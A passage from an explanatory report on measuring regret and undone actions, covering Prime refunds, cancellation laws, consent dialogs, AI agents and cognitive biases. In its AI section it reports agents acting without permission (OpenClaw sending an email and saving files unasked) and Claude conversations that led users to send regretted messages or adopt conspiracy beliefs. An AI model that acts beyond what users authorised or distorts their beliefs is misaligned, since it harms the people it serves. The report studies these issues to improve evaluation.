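|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic, from November 2025 | 3 | Nothing | $51 |
| By claim, closed in July 2026 | 10 | Confirm that she joined unintentionally or tried and failed to cancel | $51 |
| Automatic under a revised order, from October 2026 | 20 | Nothing | $200 |

The first round covered people who had joined through one of the disputed screens, and the later rounds also covered people who had tried and failed to cancel. Under the original order, a fast delivery did not count as a benefit if the customer would have got the same speed free without Prime. This rule is sensible because a person who doesn't know she is a member still gets such deliveries when she shops, so they are no evidence of whether she values her membership.

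The order did not remove the problem, though. Someone who joined Prime by accident but orders every week may get 50 free deliveries a year that she would otherwise have had to pay or wait for, so she looks like an enthusiastic member. Another person who joins deliberately in December to get three presents delivered quickly, then forgets about Prime in January, looks like someone who joined by accident.

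How well the rule works depends on how differently these groups behave. Suppose that 100 out of 1,000 members joined without knowing it, and that low use is much more common among them:

| Limit | Unknowing members under the limit | Other members under the limit | Unknowing share of all those under the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 benefits | 60 of 100 | 45 of 900 | 57% |
| 20 benefits | 90 of 100 | 270 of 900 | 25% |

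Raising the limit identifies more of the people who joined by accident, but three-quarters of all the people identified at the higher limit joined knowingly. That may be acceptable for a refund programme, because failing to repay someone may be worse than overpaying someone else. A company that used the same limit to count customers who regret joining would overstate the number by a factor of 3.6.

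According to Mint's *Amazon Prime users in US could get more cash* (2026), the FTC said the revised order was meant to distribute the remaining money faster and reach people the earlier rounds had missed, so the limit of 20 benefits shouldn't be read as an estimate of how much use makes a membership wanted. Still, a rough calculation suggests that 20 benefits is not a lot. A screen in the complaint listed delivery without Prime at $5.99. At that price, 20 deliveries would save a member about $120, less than the $139 annual fee. She would need 24 to come out ahead, unless she also used streaming or another benefit.

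The FTC reports that Amazon had issued over $845 million in refunds by September 2026. Earlier payments were capped at $51 each, so this represents at least 16 million payments. Mint adds that people had accepted considerably less than the $845 million. Payments expire after 60 days, and someone who overlooked a monthly charge may well overlook a refund cheque or email too. An unclaimed refund is therefore poor evidence that the person was happy with the subscription.

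Low use is weaker evidence of a problem when people keep a service for emergencies, such as backup or insurance. The company could ask a sample of customers who have never used the service whether they know they have it and want to keep it. A long stretch without use is stronger evidence for a gym or a streaming service, though some people keep even these because they like knowing they are available.

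### Cancellations that people begin but do not finish

A person who opens the cancellation page remembers her subscription and is at least thinking about leaving. If she then stays, she may have changed her mind, or the process may have worn her out.

Amazon employees called the old online process for leaving Prime "Iliad", after Homer's long poem. The FTC alleged that cancelling took four pages, six clicks and fifteen options, while enrolling took one or two clicks, as Courthouse News reported. The pages contained marketing for Prime, offers to change the payment plan, discounts and a summary of the services the member had used, according to *FTC Slams Amazon with Lawsuit Over Prime Subscriptions*. Amazon substantially changed the process for at least some subscribers shortly before the FTC sued.

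Some pages in the cancellation process give members useful information. If a member sees that she saved $200 on deliveries last year and stays for that reason, her choice may be closer to her considered preference than her initial decision to cancel. A fourth page that repeats the offer from the second adds only hassle. The total number of people who stay includes both those persuaded by information and those deterred by hassle, so it can't be used to tell the two groups apart.

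What people do after abandoning a cancellation is more informative. Suppose 1,000 people start to cancel and 600 finish. Of the other 400, 150 take a discount and use the service regularly for the next two months, 150 come back within two months and cancel, and 100 neither use the service nor return. The first group probably changed their minds. The second paid up to two months' extra fees because of the process, and the third would have to be surveyed to find out whether they meant to stay. The Amazon settlement treated unfinished attempts as a possible harm, so someone who entered the online cancellation process without completing it, or who accepted an offer to stay "inadvertently", could claim a refund if they had used few enough benefits.

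Complaints, like the regrets that YouTube viewers volunteered, can reveal a problem but not how common it is, since people who never notice a charge don't complain about it. A complaint such as "I only wanted free delivery" suggests a problem with the enrolment screen, while "it kept asking me if I was sure" suggests one with the cancellation process.

### Consent that people do not remember giving

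Someone who accepts tracking on a website never gets a bill, so nothing prompts her to reconsider. EU data protection law requires withdrawing consent to be as easy as giving it. But a visitor who thinks she refused has no reason to look for the withdrawal button, so withdrawals may be close to zero even if most visitors would object to being tracked.

In *Multiple Purposes, Multiple Problems*, Machuletz and Böhme (2020) ran an experiment in which 150 university students in two countries responded to dialogs requesting consent to cookies, small files that let a site recognise a returning visitor. The dialogs listed either one purpose for the cookies or three, and some had a highlighted button that selected every purpose at once. Afterwards the students reported what they thought they had accepted. The researchers then reminded them of their actual choice and asked whether they regretted it.

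Students who saw the highlighted button accepted cookies for more purposes than the control group and remembered less accurately what they had accepted. Once reminded of it, they regretted their choice more often and found the dialog more deceptive. Listing three purposes instead of one made no clear difference. But with about 50 students in each of three groups, the margin of error on a difference between two percentages could be as much as 20 points, so the study could easily have missed a moderate effect.

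The students had to learn what they had accepted before they could say whether they regretted it, just as a shopper has to know about the unwrapping service. A website can follow the same sequence by asking a sample of visitors what they accepted, showing them the record, and only then asking whether they would keep or change that choice. If they can change it on the spot, reversing it takes almost no effort.

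The reminder may create some regret, because telling people that they accepted more than they thought hints that something went wrong. The control group received the same reminder, so the difference between the groups is more trustworthy than the level of regret in either. Students are also not typical of all web users, and a choice in a study may matter less to them than one on a site they use every day.

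### How cancellation laws change the figures

Laws that make leaving easier raise the number of reversals even if nobody's opinion of the product has changed.

In the European Union, people who buy online can withdraw from most contracts within 14 days without giving a reason. Directive 2023/2673, which member states had to apply from 19 June 2026, requires sellers to offer a withdrawal function on the website or app where the customer made the contract. The seller must label it "withdraw from contract here" or something equally clear and keep it available throughout the withdrawal period. The seller must also send an acknowledgement with the date and time once the customer has confirmed the withdrawal.

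The function gives evaluators a precise record of early second thoughts, but it makes withdrawal rates from before and after its introduction hard to compare. If a shop's withdrawals rise from 3% in May to 5% in July, the increase may come from customers who were previously put off by having to write an email. The shop can ask customers why they are withdrawing but can't require an answer. The function also covers only withdrawal from a recent contract. A subscriber who wants to leave after eight months has to cancel in the ordinary way, which national law may regulate separately. Germany, for example, has required a cancellation button for many online subscriptions since 2022.

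The United Kingdom passed broader subscription rules in the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024. They will require clear information before sign-up, reminders before certain renewals, a straightforward way to cancel, and further cooling-off periods after a free trial and when a long contract renews. The government has postponed their start until autumn 2026 at the earliest. Until they take effect, subscribers mainly have the older 14-day right to cancel an online contract and the general law against unfair practices. A British company therefore needs to record which rules applied to each customer on each date.

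A reminder is weaker than the forced choice that Einav and colleagues simulated, because a subscriber who ignores it still renews. But it prompts subscribers to reconsider on a date the company knows, much as a card expiry does. If cancellations jump in the week after a reminder, many of the people who cancelled had probably not been thinking about the subscription. If unfinished cancellations jump too, the cancellation process needs improvement.

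The United States has no general federal rule that prescribes a cancellation button. The FTC adopted a "click-to-cancel" rule in 2024, but a federal appeals court struck it down on procedural grounds in July 2025. The Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act, under which the FTC sued Amazon, still requires online sellers of automatically renewing subscriptions to disclose the terms, get express informed consent and provide a simple way to stop the charges. Some states have stricter laws. Amazon's settlement adds further duties, such as providing a clear button for declining Prime and letting customers cancel through the same medium they used to join. A new FTC rule would replace those settlement terms while it was in effect.

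Suppose a service has 1,000 subscribers, of whom 200 want to leave but have given up trying. It normally loses 20 people a month. The law then forces it to add a simple cancellation button, and 150 of the 200 leave in the first month along with the usual 20. The cancellation rate jumps from 2% to 17%, though the service is no worse than before and now treats its subscribers better. Most of the people who left that month had wanted to leave for some time, so the company should treat their cancellations as a backlog caused by the old cancellation process and start its new baseline a few months later.

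## Reading undone actions and regret in the use of AI assistants

Someone who joined Amazon Prime by accident clicked the button herself. But an AI agent, which is an assistant that can act as well as answer, may send an email or save a file while doing a task without the user making any choice about it. An agent can log everything it does, so an evaluator can usually find out what happened, but it is harder to find out whether the user would have agreed to it.

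### What an assistant can record

| Record | What it may show | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | The user agreed to an action beforehand | Whether she read the request, and every action that went ahead without one |
| Interruption | She stopped the agent while it was working | Anything the agent finished before she noticed |
| Edit | She changed the result | Changes she made in another program, and faults she put up with |
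| Undo | She reversed an action soon afterwards | Actions she never noticed or had no way to undo |
| Revert | Somebody restored an earlier version, perhaps weeks later | Faults that people repaired with new work, and faults nobody has found |
| Later complaint | She told the assistant or the company that she was unhappy | Regrets she kept to herself or told a friend |

Agent actions need the user's approval less and less often, though approval looks like the strongest of these signals because it comes before the action and seems to be the consent that an evaluator wants. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that newer users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%, even though the default setting at the time was to ask before each action. According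 to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a classifier now replaces those requests by default on several of the company's plans and tries to block irreversible or destructive actions. When the classifier lets an action through, the log contains no judgement by the user.

Simon Willison, a programmer who blogs about AI tools, thinks this is better than asking people to click "OK" every few steps, because they get tired of it and stop being careful. Resilient Cyber's newsletter article *the human in the loop illusion* quotes a 93% approval rate for agents' requests. That rate could mean that nearly all the requests were fine or that people had stopped reading them. Logging how long each request stayed on the screen and whether the user opened the details would help distinguish the two.

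Interruptions take more effort, but people interrupt for many reasons. Anthropic had its model Claude sort a sample of 500,000 interruptions. In 32% of them, the user was supplying missing technical context or a correction. In 17%, Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user already had enough help to carry on alone. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% among people with around 10 sessions. They were approving fewer actions in advance, so they had more occasion to step in later, and had not necessarily become less happy with the agent.

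Users mostly object after the agent has finished. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions in which open-source developers worked with coding agents. Users interrupted the agent in 4.5% of turns and pushed back in 45.7%, by correcting it, rejecting its work or reporting a failure. A count of interruptions would have missed about nine-tenths of these objections. But a correction is often just the next step in the work. Someone who sees a draft web page and asks for a smaller heading may have needed the draft to find out what she wanted.

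*Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (2026) defines measures of what happens when a user takes over from a web agent. Suppose an agent takes 12 steps towards booking a train, the user takes 3 herself, and the agent finishes with another 5. There was one intervention in 20 actions, so the intervention frequency is 0.05. The intensity, which is the ratio of human steps to agent steps, is 3/17, or about 0.18. The handback rate is the share of interventions after which the agent resumes work, which is 100% here. If she had finished the booking herself, it would have been zero, perhaps because she had lost confidence in the agent or preferred to type in her own card number.

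### Actions that leave no reversal

Nobody can take back an email once the recipient has read it. If an agent edits 100 files and sends 100 emails, and its users undo five of the edits, the reversal rate is 5% for the edits and zero for the emails. An evaluator who compared the two rates would conclude that the emails were safer to delegate.

Irreversible actions seem rare when counted one by one. In a sample of nearly a million actions by agents built on Claude, Anthropic found that only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible, such as emailing a customer. Claude made these classifications, and it could not see everything that happened outside the exchange. The sample also gives most weight to jobs with many small steps, such as repeated file edits. If irreversible actions fell at random, a task with 50 steps would have a chance of

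1 − 0.992⁵⁰ ≈ 33%

of including at least one. They don't fall at random, since some kinds of task never involve one and others always end with one, but 0.8% of actions could still mean a much larger share of tasks.

The nearest thing to undoing an email is sending another to repair the damage. An assistant could log when a user writes to the same person again within a day, and whether the second message corrects or apologises for the first. This would catch some regrets, but not those of users who decide that a second email would make things worse.

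### Delegation regret

In *Assistant or Actor?*, Pochampally, An and Chen (2026) introduced the term "delegation regret" for regret that an AI agent acted beyond what the person would have authorised, even if the result was good. They asked 20 computer science undergraduates at Virginia Tech to carry out five everyday tasks with OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on the user's own computer and can read and write files and send messages. The tasks used realistic fake files and a test email account. After each task, the students gave seven ratings from 1 to 5 and wrote down what had been most confusing or risky.

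| Task | Success | Trust | Wish for approval beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a tuition deadline among mixed documents | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Write and send an email to a professor | 3.70 | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Compare three internship offers | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan a two-day schedule | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Check which version of an assignment to submit | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.40 |

The students' wish for approval was clearly higher on the email task than on any other, and their trust was clearly lower than on any other except perhaps the schedule task. All 20 students mentioned that OpenClaw had sent the email without asking, and 18 wanted a preview.

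Pochampally and colleagues had designed the assignment check to have the highest stakes, but students were about as relaxed over it as over finding a deadline, so the seriousness of the task doesn't explain the difference. In the assignment check, OpenClaw only told students which file to submit, and they could check its answer before acting on it. The email had already gone to someone else. Pochampally and colleagues suggest that students wanted control because the email was both irreversible and visible to another person, but they acknowledge that the two tasks differ in too many ways to prove it.

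Nobody asked the students whether they regretted delegating the email, so the study doesn't show how many did. A question about the riskiest part of a task invites people to find a fault, so 20 mentions out of 20 are not a regret rate of 100%. The students also had instructions to have the email sent. One admitted telling OpenClaw to send it but still thought it should have stopped for a review first. She had authorised an email, though not that text. If she had seen the draft, she might have changed a sentence or sent it unchanged. Her wish to be asked first is reasonable, but it doesn't show that she would have refused.

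The email also got the lowest rating for success, so its mediocre quality may explain some of the lost trust. Comparing the students who rated it 5 with those who rated it 3 would help settle this, but the published averages don't allow that comparison.

Every student did the tasks in the same order and used a version of OpenClaw that sends emails without a preview, so an agent with a compose window might have produced quite different ratings. Pochampally and colleagues expect that people would object more strongly if a real professor were going to read the email, and that less technical users would be more cautious than computer science students. Both guesses are plausible, but the study didn't test them. The study is good evidence that this kind of complaint exists, but a rather poor basis for estimating how common it is.

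In the scheduling task, OpenClaw saved the schedule as a file without telling the students, and 8 of the 20 wrote that this had surprised them. Because the sample is small, the share among similar students could be anywhere from about 22% to 61%. A user could delete the file in a second, but only if she knew it existed. So if a log shows no undo, the user may have been unable to reverse the action, unaware of it, or happy with it.

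### Regret that people voice to the assistant

Some people go back to the assistant and complain. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for such complaints in 1.5 million conversations from one week of December 2025 on Claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer chatbot. They were studying conversations that could lead people to form false beliefs, make value judgements that are not really their own, or act against their values.

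Language models, rather than researchers, read the individual conversations. A small model first discarded irrelevant ones, such as purely technical requests. A larger model then rated each remaining conversation's potential for harm as none, mild, moderate or severe. If the rating was moderate or severe, the model also checked for signs that the harm had happened. These included expressions of regret about actions, such as a user saying she should have listened to her intuition, and things a user had done because of a false belief.

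| | Actions against the person's own values | Distorted beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all conversations | 0.018% | 0.048% |
| Number this implies in 1.5 million | About 270 | About 720 |
| Size of the group that Sharma and colleagues describe | About 50 | About 50 |
| What people in that group did | Sent messages that Claude had drafted or coached to partners, former partners and relatives | Came to believe in conspiracies or surveillance, then cancelled subscriptions, ended relationships or confronted people |
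| What they said afterwards | Often that they regretted it at once and that the message didn't sound like them | Mostly that they still believed it |

People in the second group lost money, relationships and in some cases their health, but most voiced no regret and still believed that Claude had helped them see the truth. This is an extreme case of the uninformed judge problem. An evaluator who ranked the two groups by regret would conclude that the drafted messages were the serious problem and the conspiracy theories were fine. For harms of this kind, evaluators need to check whether what the assistant told the user was true.

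Ratings given at the time are no better. Sharma and colleagues examined a separate sample of over 500,000 interactions that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Interactions with moderate or severe potential for harm got a higher share of thumbs-up than average, which ought to worry any company that trains its models on such ratings. The share was also above average when people had acted on distorted beliefs. It was well below average for interactions with regretted actions, but this is partly circular, since regret was one of the signs used to identify them. Users who leave ratings are also self-selected, and nobody knows how they would have rated a more careful answer.

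Sharma and colleagues regard their counts as a lower bound, and it is easy to see why. A regret enters the count only if the user comes back to the same conversation and voices it there. Suppose 1,000 people send a message that an assistant wrote for them, and 200 come to regret it. If a quarter of the 200 ever reopen that conversation, half of those mention their regret, and the model recognises nine in ten of the mentions, the count is

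200 × 0.25 × 0.5 × 0.9 ≈ 22,

or about a ninth of the true number. The rest start a new conversation, talk to a friend or never use the assistant again.

Users who return to a conversation are also unrepresentative, so the recorded regrets will lean towards heavy users and small, repeated decisions. Someone who asks an assistant to word every text to her boyfriend returns to the same conversation several times a day and has many chances to express regret. But a user who asked once for a resignation letter has no reason to return, even if she deeply regrets resigning.

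Classifier errors could also make the count too high. Sharma and colleagues describe 13,172 conversations with moderate or severe potential for harmful actions. If these come from the main sample, as they seem to, the 270 cases are about 2% of them, and a classifier that wrongly flagged regret in 1% would have produced about half of the 270. The models' severity ratings fell within one level of a human's over 95% of the time, but this is an easy test on a four-level scale, because a model that always answered "mild" would pass it for every conversation that wasn't severe. The true number of regrets is probably still much higher than 270, but the 270 may include quite a few false alarms.

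Changes over time are harder still to interpret. Among the rated interactions, signs that harm had happened became more common in the summer of 2025 and then less common. Users may have had more to regret that summer, or they may have become more willing to confide in Claude.

### Accepted code and surviving code

Programmers undo an assistant's work more systematically than anyone else, because their tools keep every version. A developer who is satisfied with a set of changes saves it to the project's history as a "commit", so an evaluator can compare what the agent wrote with what the developer kept.

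In the sessions that Baumann and colleagues collected, 59.4% of the code that agents wrote ended up in a commit. Developers discarded about 30% of the agents' code, and the agents themselves overwrote most of the rest, typically because the user had asked for something different. The developers had all chosen to publish their session logs, so they are probably more enthusiastic about these tools than most developers.

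A developer who accepts a block of code and deletes it an hour later counts as satisfied in the acceptance rate but not in the survival rate, which measures how much accepted code is kept. Survival is usually the better measure because it reflects a second look. But developers don't always discard code because it disappointed them. A developer may ask for three versions of a page to pick one, just as a shopper may order jeans in three sizes to find the pair that fits.

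Surviving code isn't always a success either. When agents wrote practically all the committed code, which Baumann and colleagues call vibe coding, 65.0% of the agents' output survived, compared with 55.9% when people and agents wrote it together. But vibe coding also introduced 0.47 security weaknesses per thousand lines, according to an automated scanner, compared with 0.15 for joint work and 0.12 when people wrote all the code. Baumann and colleagues note that users who hand over everything may be looking less closely. Their projects may also differ in other ways, so the higher rate of weaknesses may not be due only to how they worked.

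### What a flat revert rate can show

A commit is still an early judgment of the code, because some faults appear only when colleagues and customers start to use it, and the team may then revert the change. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) followed 802 developers at a software company whose chief technology officer had asked them in June 2025 to double their output with AI, measured in merged pull requests. A pull request is a proposed set of changes that colleagues can review before it becomes part of the product.

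By April 2026, the average active developer was producing 44.3 pull requests a month, up from 21.2 in early 2025. About 90% carried a label attributing them to AI. The share of pull requests that were reverts stayed flat or fell slightly, so developers appeared to be doing twice as much without regretting a larger share of it.

However, if the share of reverts stays flat while the total number of changes grows, the number of reverts grows too. He and colleagues estimate that each developer's reverts rose by a factor of 1.4 while all pull requests rose by a factor of 1.8. At those rates, a team that used to make 1,000 changes a month, including 50 reverts, would now make 1,800, including 70 reverts. The share would fall from 5% to 3.9%, but the team would have 20 more problems a month to deal with.

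Reverting a change also requires someone to notice that it was bad. Suppose that a share f of changes are ones the team would have rejected if it had understood them, and that people find and revert a share d of those. The revert rate is then

r = f × d.

If f = 10% and d = 50%, r is 5%. If the code gets worse, raising f to 20%, but people check it half as carefully, lowering d to 25%, r is still 5%.

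People may have been reviewing code less carefully. The share of pull requests that at least one human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share in which a reviewer wrote a comment fell from about 39% to 21%. Automated reviews rose from about 19% to 84% and took over part of the work. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found a similar decline across 224 organisations. By June 2026, reviewers were writing only 36% as many comments per thousand lines on AI-assisted changes as they had written on all changes in early 2024. However, according to *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026), the share of agents' pull requests that projects merged without any review fell from over 50% to roughly 12% by February 2026, close to the figure for human work.

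He and colleagues argue that less review before merging should instead have raised the revert rate, by letting more faulty code through. The argument has some force, because customers who can't log in will complain however little the reviewers read. The flat rate is therefore decent evidence that the company did not suffer a wave of obvious failures. It is much weaker evidence about less visible faults, such as a security weakness or a module that nobody will understand in two years. He and colleagues likewise report only that they see no sign of a sudden drop in quality, and they say they can't rule out other downsides.

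The delay between a change and its revert can also hide a problem when output is growing. If a team makes 1,000 changes in January and 2,000 in April, and always reverts 5% of its changes three months later, April has 50 reverts among 2,000 changes. The revert rate appears to be 2.5%, half the true rate. Most reverts probably come sooner, which would make the distortion smaller.

Developers may also repair a bad change instead of reverting it, especially now that an agent can write the repair in minutes. Bug-fix pull requests per developer rose by a factor of 2.6, faster than pull requests overall. He and colleagues could not tell whether the bugs were old or new, but they found that developers were no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature soon after merging an AI-labelled change.

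AI-labelled pull requests were 6.7 percentage points less likely to be reverts than other pull requests by the same developer in the same month. This figure measures how often AI-labelled changes undid earlier work, not how often people undid the AI's work.

To measure f directly, a team could pick 100 merged changes at random each month, ask an experienced developer to read them carefully, and record how many she would have rejected. The result wouldn't depend on whether anyone had already noticed the faults.

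### Pairing actions with a later question

Similarly, a company that runs an assistant can ask its users about a sample of the assistant's actions. It should start with actions that are hard to reverse, visible to other people or costly, and with changes to files that the user didn't mention. For each one, the company needs a record that will still make sense a week later.

| What to save | Why |
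|---|---|
| The user's request, in her own words | Shows what she had asked for |
| The action itself, including the recipient and the full text | Lets her judge what actually happened instead of what she remembers |
| Whether the assistant asked first, how long she took to answer, and whether she opened the preview | Separates considered approvals from reflexes |
| Whether she could undo the action, for how long, and whether the assistant told her about it | Explains why an undo is missing |
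| Any later edit, undo, revert or correcting message | Links the reversal to the action |

The company then shows her the action and asks, "If the assistant had shown you this first, would you have authorised it?" She can answer "yes", "yes, with changes", "no" or "I don't remember". A second question asks whether the assistant should have checked with her. Her two answers separate the complaints that the OpenClaw study grouped as one.

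| Would she have authorised it? | Should it have asked? | What the answers suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | The assistant was right to go ahead |
| Yes | Yes | She wanted a preview, but the action was acceptable |
| Yes, with changes | Yes | The preview would have improved the result |
| No | Yes | Delegation regret |

A user who gets an angry reply to an email her AI assistant sent will be tempted to say that she would never have authorised it. The company should therefore ask some users, before a reply arrives, whether they would have authorised the email.

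The company should also sample rare, irreversible actions much more heavily than common ones. Suppose that in one month an assistant makes 10,000 file edits and 1,000 calendar changes and sends 100 emails. The company asks users about 100 actions of each type, and everyone answers.

| | File edits | Calendar changes | Emails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 10,000 | 1,000 | 100 |
| "No" answers out of 100 | 2 | 5 | 12 |
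| Estimated number that users would not have authorised | 200 | 50 | 12 |
| Undone, according to the log | 150 | 40 | 0 |

The company can use the log to estimate unwanted file edits and calendar changes fairly well, but not unwanted emails. If it had picked 300 actions at random, it would have asked about only two or three emails. The estimate for file edits is rough, since finding 2 unwanted edits among the 100 it asked about is compatible with a total of about 55 to 700. But the company can improve the estimate by asking about more edits, and most are easy to undo anyway.

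As in the checkout test, the company should include some placebos, such as an email the user rewrote line by line before telling the assistant to send it. If 3% of people say they would not have authorised these, a rate of 4% for other emails means very little. The company can also compare later answers with approvals given at the time. If users disown 10% of the actions they approved within two seconds and only 1% of those they approved after opening the preview, the quick approvals are poor evidence of consent.

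Finally, the company should ask users about actions the assistant held back, because counts of undone actions don't include them. An assistant that never sends anything causes no delegation regret but is not much use. If users say they would have authorised 90 of every 100 emails that a classifier blocked, the classifier is too strict.

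## Correcting for luck, hindsight and people who do not answer

Suppose a shop asks everyone who bought the unwrapping service whether they regret it, and 30% of those who answer say yes. Some of that 30% wanted the service and are annoyed only because the delivery crew scratched the floor. Other customers never wanted it but answer no because they have forgotten the checkout. The figure also leaves out most customers, because they ignored the survey. An evaluator can avoid some of these errors by changing how they ask, and work out how much the rest might matter.

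### Judging a decision by its result

A good choice can turn out badly, and people find it hard to judge a choice separately from its outcome. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, had 20 students rate medical decisions from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a doctor chose to perform a heart bypass that would relieve a man's pain and add five years to his life expectancy, though 8% of patients died from it. The decision's average rating was 0.85 when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died. Across seven such pairs of outcomes, ratings averaged 0.70 points higher after a success.

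Baron and Hershey asked eight of the students whether results ought to affect the ratings. Seven said no, but their ratings showed the bias too. Four of the eight believed they had ignored the results, though all four had rated successes higher.

Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the bypass case with 692 people online. Each person saw only one version, so nobody could remember and repeat an earlier rating. Participants rated the doctor's decision 1.81 when the operation succeeded and 0.45 when it failed. Unlike the students, most of them thought the result should count. Only 44 said it should not, and even they rated the decision 1.71 on average after a success and 0.96 after a failure. Adding "please ignore how things turned out" to a survey is therefore unlikely to do much, because most customers may think the outcome should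 count and the rest may be influenced by it anyway.

Both experiments were about other people's decisions. A shopper judging her own purchase knows what she was thinking at the time, which might reduce the bias, but she also bears the loss. The size of the bias may therefore be quite different for her.

The best way to limit the effect of luck and hindsight is to ask customers about their choice before they know how it turned out. A travel site can show customers the refund terms again a week after booking and ask whether they would still choose the same ticket. If it can only ask after the trip, it should count regret separately for customers who travelled and those who had to cancel. Otherwise, if more people than usual fall ill one winter, overall regret about a non-refundable ticket that saves $100 could rise even though the interface has not changed.

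| | Share who regret the ticket | Share of travellers, ordinary winter | Share of travellers, bad winter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had to cancel | 80% | 5% | 15% |
| Did not have to cancel | 4% | 95% | 85% |
| All travellers | – | 7.8% regret | 15.4% regret |

Regret has nearly doubled although the page is the same. To correct for this, the site weights both winters' answers by the ordinary 5% chance of cancelling, which gives a regret rate of 7.8% for each winter. The 4% in the second row deserve particular attention because they regret a ticket that saved them money.

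This correction assumes that the page didn't cause the cancellations. If a redesign hides the refund terms and so attracts more people with doubtful visas, the extra cancellations are part of the harm, but the weighting would remove them from the figures. Results can also be evidence about the odds, as Baron and Hershey point out. If 15% of travellers cancel every winter, a page that puts the figure at 5% is wrong.

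### Believing afterwards that the result was foreseeable

An earlier section suggested asking customers whether they would buy again knowing only what they could have known then. Hindsight makes that question harder to answer. In the experiments reported in *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003, reprinted from 1975), students read a short passage about an unfamiliar event, such as the war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. One group estimated the chances of four possible outcomes without knowing what had happened. Each of four other groups read that a different one of those outcomes had occurred.

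Students who didn't know the result gave a British victory a 33.8% chance, and those who had read that the British won gave it 57.2%. The estimated chance of a Gurkha victory rose from 21.3% to 38.4% among students who had read, falsely, that the Gurkhas won. In all 24 comparisons, students gave an outcome a higher chance after reading that it had happened, with an average rise of 10.8 percentage points. Fischhoff then told another 80 students to answer as they would have without knowing the result, but they still overestimated what they would have known.

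Fischhoff calculated that learning a result roughly doubled its apparent odds. Suppose a traveller put her chance of cancelling at 15% when she booked. Doubling the odds from 15 to 85 to 30 to 85 raises that chance to about 26%, and the cheap ticket stops being the better buy at 25%. If she then has to cancel and hindsight affects her as much as it did Fischhoff's students, she will conclude that she should have known better, although her choice was sound.

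Hindsight also changes the reasons people give. Students who had read that the British won thought it highly relevant that British officers had learned caution after sharp setbacks, while those who had read that the Gurkhas won thought this much less relevant. A customer whose kettle has broken may sincerely say that the wording about repairs was the most important thing on the page, though she barely glanced at it when she declined the plan.

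Attempts to replicate hindsight bias have had mixed results. FORRT, a group that promotes reproducible research, keeps an online atlas of replications. Its entry *Hindsight is not equal to foresight* lists one successful and two failed replications of Fischhoff's paper. Chen and colleagues replicated the effect in 2021 with 890 people, using the task in which people try to ignore the result. Seda and colleagues failed to replicate it in 2025 and concluded that the original experiment replicates poorly. Another entry, *On the psychology of experimental surprises*, lists another successful replication by Chen and colleagues, on a related task, with an average effect of 0.40 standard deviations among 608 people. The bias probably exists, but an evaluator shouldn't assume it doubles the odds in every survey.

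The travel site can correct for hindsight bias without knowing how large it is. When customers book, the site can ask a random sample of them how likely they think they are to cancel, and keep the answers. It can then compare a customer's regret with what she expected at the time instead of what she now thinks she expected.

### Remembering the chosen option as better than it was

Memory can also hide regret. In *Misremembrance of Options Past*, Mather, Shafir and Johnson (2000) had people choose between two options, such as two job candidates, each with good and bad features. Later they showed participants a list of features and asked which option each had belonged to. People tended to credit good features to the option they had chosen and bad ones to the option they had rejected.

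Henkel and Mather (2007) found that people's memories favour whichever option they believe they chose, even when they are wrong about which one that was. A subscriber might recall that her plan included free repairs when only the plan she rejected did, and so report no regret. A customer who wrongly thinks she deliberately added the unwrapping service may remember good reasons for doing so.

To measure how much seeing the original screen changes reported regret, an evaluator can ask customers whether they regret their plan, show them a copy of that screen with both options, and ask again. If 10% report regret from memory and 18% after seeing the screen, the second figure is based on better information. Some of the increase may come from being asked twice, so a comparison group should answer twice without seeing the screen.

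### Predicting regret instead of measuring it

Customers may mispredict how much they will regret each option, so asking them at the checkout, though quicker than asking later, may give wrong answers. In *Looking forward to looking backward*, Gilbert, Morewedge and colleagues (2004) found that students overestimated how much more they would regret narrowly losing a contest than losing it clearly. Subway riders made the same mistake about narrowly missing a train. Gilbert and colleagues suggest that people who pay to avoid future regret may be buying emotional insurance they don't need. A protection plan for a £30 kettle could be an example.

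The students in that contest received a consolation prize, which may have softened the loss. Fernandez-Duque and Landers (2008), in *Feeling more regret than I would have imagined*, ran a similar contest without one. Students arranged household products by price in two ways and picked the arrangement they thought more likely to be right. Those who then learned that the other arrangement was correct marked their regret at 146 on a 225-millimetre line. Students who only imagined this result marked 104, so in this contest people felt more regret than others predicted.

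One weakness of that result is that Fernandez-Duque and Landers excluded 12 of the 30 students who experienced the narrow loss, because those students doubted the rigged feedback. They reported less regret, and including them would lower the group's average to about 125. *Biased Forecasting of Postdecisional Affect* found that people predicted too much regret about a failed negotiation and, marginally, too little about course marks.

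An evaluator can't fix this by subtracting a standard amount from every forecast. If the shop can't wait for real regret before making a decision, it can collect forecasts from everyone and later reports from a random few hundred, and learn how the two relate for its own products. It would need to check again for a new product.

### Regretting actions sooner and omissions longer

Gilovich and Medvec (1994), in *The Temporal Pattern to the Experience of Regret*, asked 77 people about the biggest regrets of their lives. Of the regrets that concerned an action or a failure to act, 63% were about something the person had not done. Scenario studies had found that people expect an action that goes wrong to hurt more than a failure to act with an equally bad result. Gilovich and Medvec proposed that actions hurt more at first and failures to act hurt more in the long run, which would explain both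 findings.

One study asked 32 people whether their most regrettable action or their most regrettable omission troubled them more. Larger replications have found a weaker pattern.

| | People | Recent regrets: action worse | Lifetime regrets: action worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gilovich and Medvec | 32, asked about both periods | 53% | 16% |
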